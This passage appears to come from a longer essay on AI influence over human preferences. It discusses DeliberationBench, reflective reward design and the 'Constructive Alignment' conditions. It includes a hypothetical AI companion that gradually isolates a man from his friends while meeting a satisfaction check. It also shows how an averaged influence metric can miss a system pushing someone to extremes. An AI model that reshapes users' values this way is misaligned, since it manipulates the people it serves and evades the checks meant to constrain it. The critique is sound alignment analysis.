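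*DeliberationBench* (2026) looks for a better standard by comparing the influence of language models with that of deliberative polls. 4,088 Americans each discussed policy questions with one of six models. On a scale from 0 to 10, their opinions moved by an average of 0.94 points on questions from America in One Room and 1.30 points on questions from a forum run with Meta. Opinions also became more polarized, although the difference from the control group could be due to chance. The comparison makes sense because good advice should sometimes change people's minds, but it is only as good as the polls, and the Dallas weekend's effect on policy views did not last.

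A machine can also guide a person's reflection instead of predicting it. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), a language model leads each person through a dialogue about their values, and the researchers use it to model how that person wants an AI to behave. The paper argues that people form many of their preferences through this kind of reflection. If so, the machine's questions help determine the person's answers, and Armstrong's worry applies even when the machine has no motive to steer anyone.

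### When the system shapes the person who judges it

*Constructive Alignment* also assumes that people form preferences partly through their dealings with AI, and it tries to specify which kinds of influence are acceptable. Its reflective-endorsement score, J<sub>refl</sub>, is the person's dissatisfaction at the end with the whole history of the interaction, τ. The condition is

J<sub>refl</sub>(τ) < ε<sub>refl</sub>,

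where ε<sub>refl</sub> is the most dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate.

Suppose a man spends a year with an AI companion that gradually teaches him to prefer its company to that of his friends. By the end of the year he no longer wants to see them and regrets nothing, so J<sub>refl</sub> is zero. Another man's AI nagged him into keeping up with his friends, and he still resents the nagging, so his J<sub>refl</sub> is higher. A system can meet the condition by giving people what they value or by changing what they value, and changing it may be easier.

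The paper includes four other conditions. A system must not create too much conflict among a person's wants, goals and values, or increase factual errors that affect their preferences. When the system is unsure what the person wants, it should preserve their options. It must also keep its influence on their preferences within set limits.

The companion might meet most of these conditions. It has told the man nothing false, and he feels no conflict about losing friends he doesn't want. By the end it can also be quite sure what he wants, so it has little reason to preserve his options. The limit on influence therefore has to do most of the work. *Constructive Alignment* defines influence at time t as

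Δ(t) = d(E<sub>π</sub>[θ<sub>t</sub>], E<sub>π₀</sub>[θ<sub>t</sub>]).

Here θ<sub>t</sub> is the person's preferences at time t, π is the system's way of acting, and π₀ is a baseline, such as leaving the person alone. E is an average over possible outcomes, and d measures the distance between the two averages. The designers set one limit on this distance at any time and another on the sum of the distances.

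Comparing averages can miss a system's influence. Suppose a woman gives liberty a weight of 0.5 and would keep it there without the system. A system that is equally likely to push her to 0 or to 1 leaves the average at 0.5, so its measured influence is zero, even though it is certain to make her an extremist. Designers could fix this by comparing the full range of outcomes. The paper also presents the limit on Δ(t) as a limit on the speed of change, but Δ(t) is the total gap from the baseline, so a system could reach the limit in one step.

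Choosing the baseline is harder. For education, *Constructive Alignment* suggests comparing the system with a human tutor. It acknowledges that leaving people alone is the wrong standard when their existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction. Under that standard, the limit would keep the system from doing much to change the commitment to serving that Sen's housewife learned from the people around her. If the designers instead compare her with a woman who had a freer upbringing, they have already decided which preferences she should have had. The paper states that its conditions rest on value judgments and that other sets are possible.

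Designers could try to avoid such judgments by giving every possible version of the person a veto. *Constructive Alignment* describes such a rule from Carroll and colleagues, under which a system may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to all the preferences under consideration. The paper predicts that such a system would often do nothing. A parent who followed this rule could hardly send a child to school, since some of the adults the child might become would resent it.
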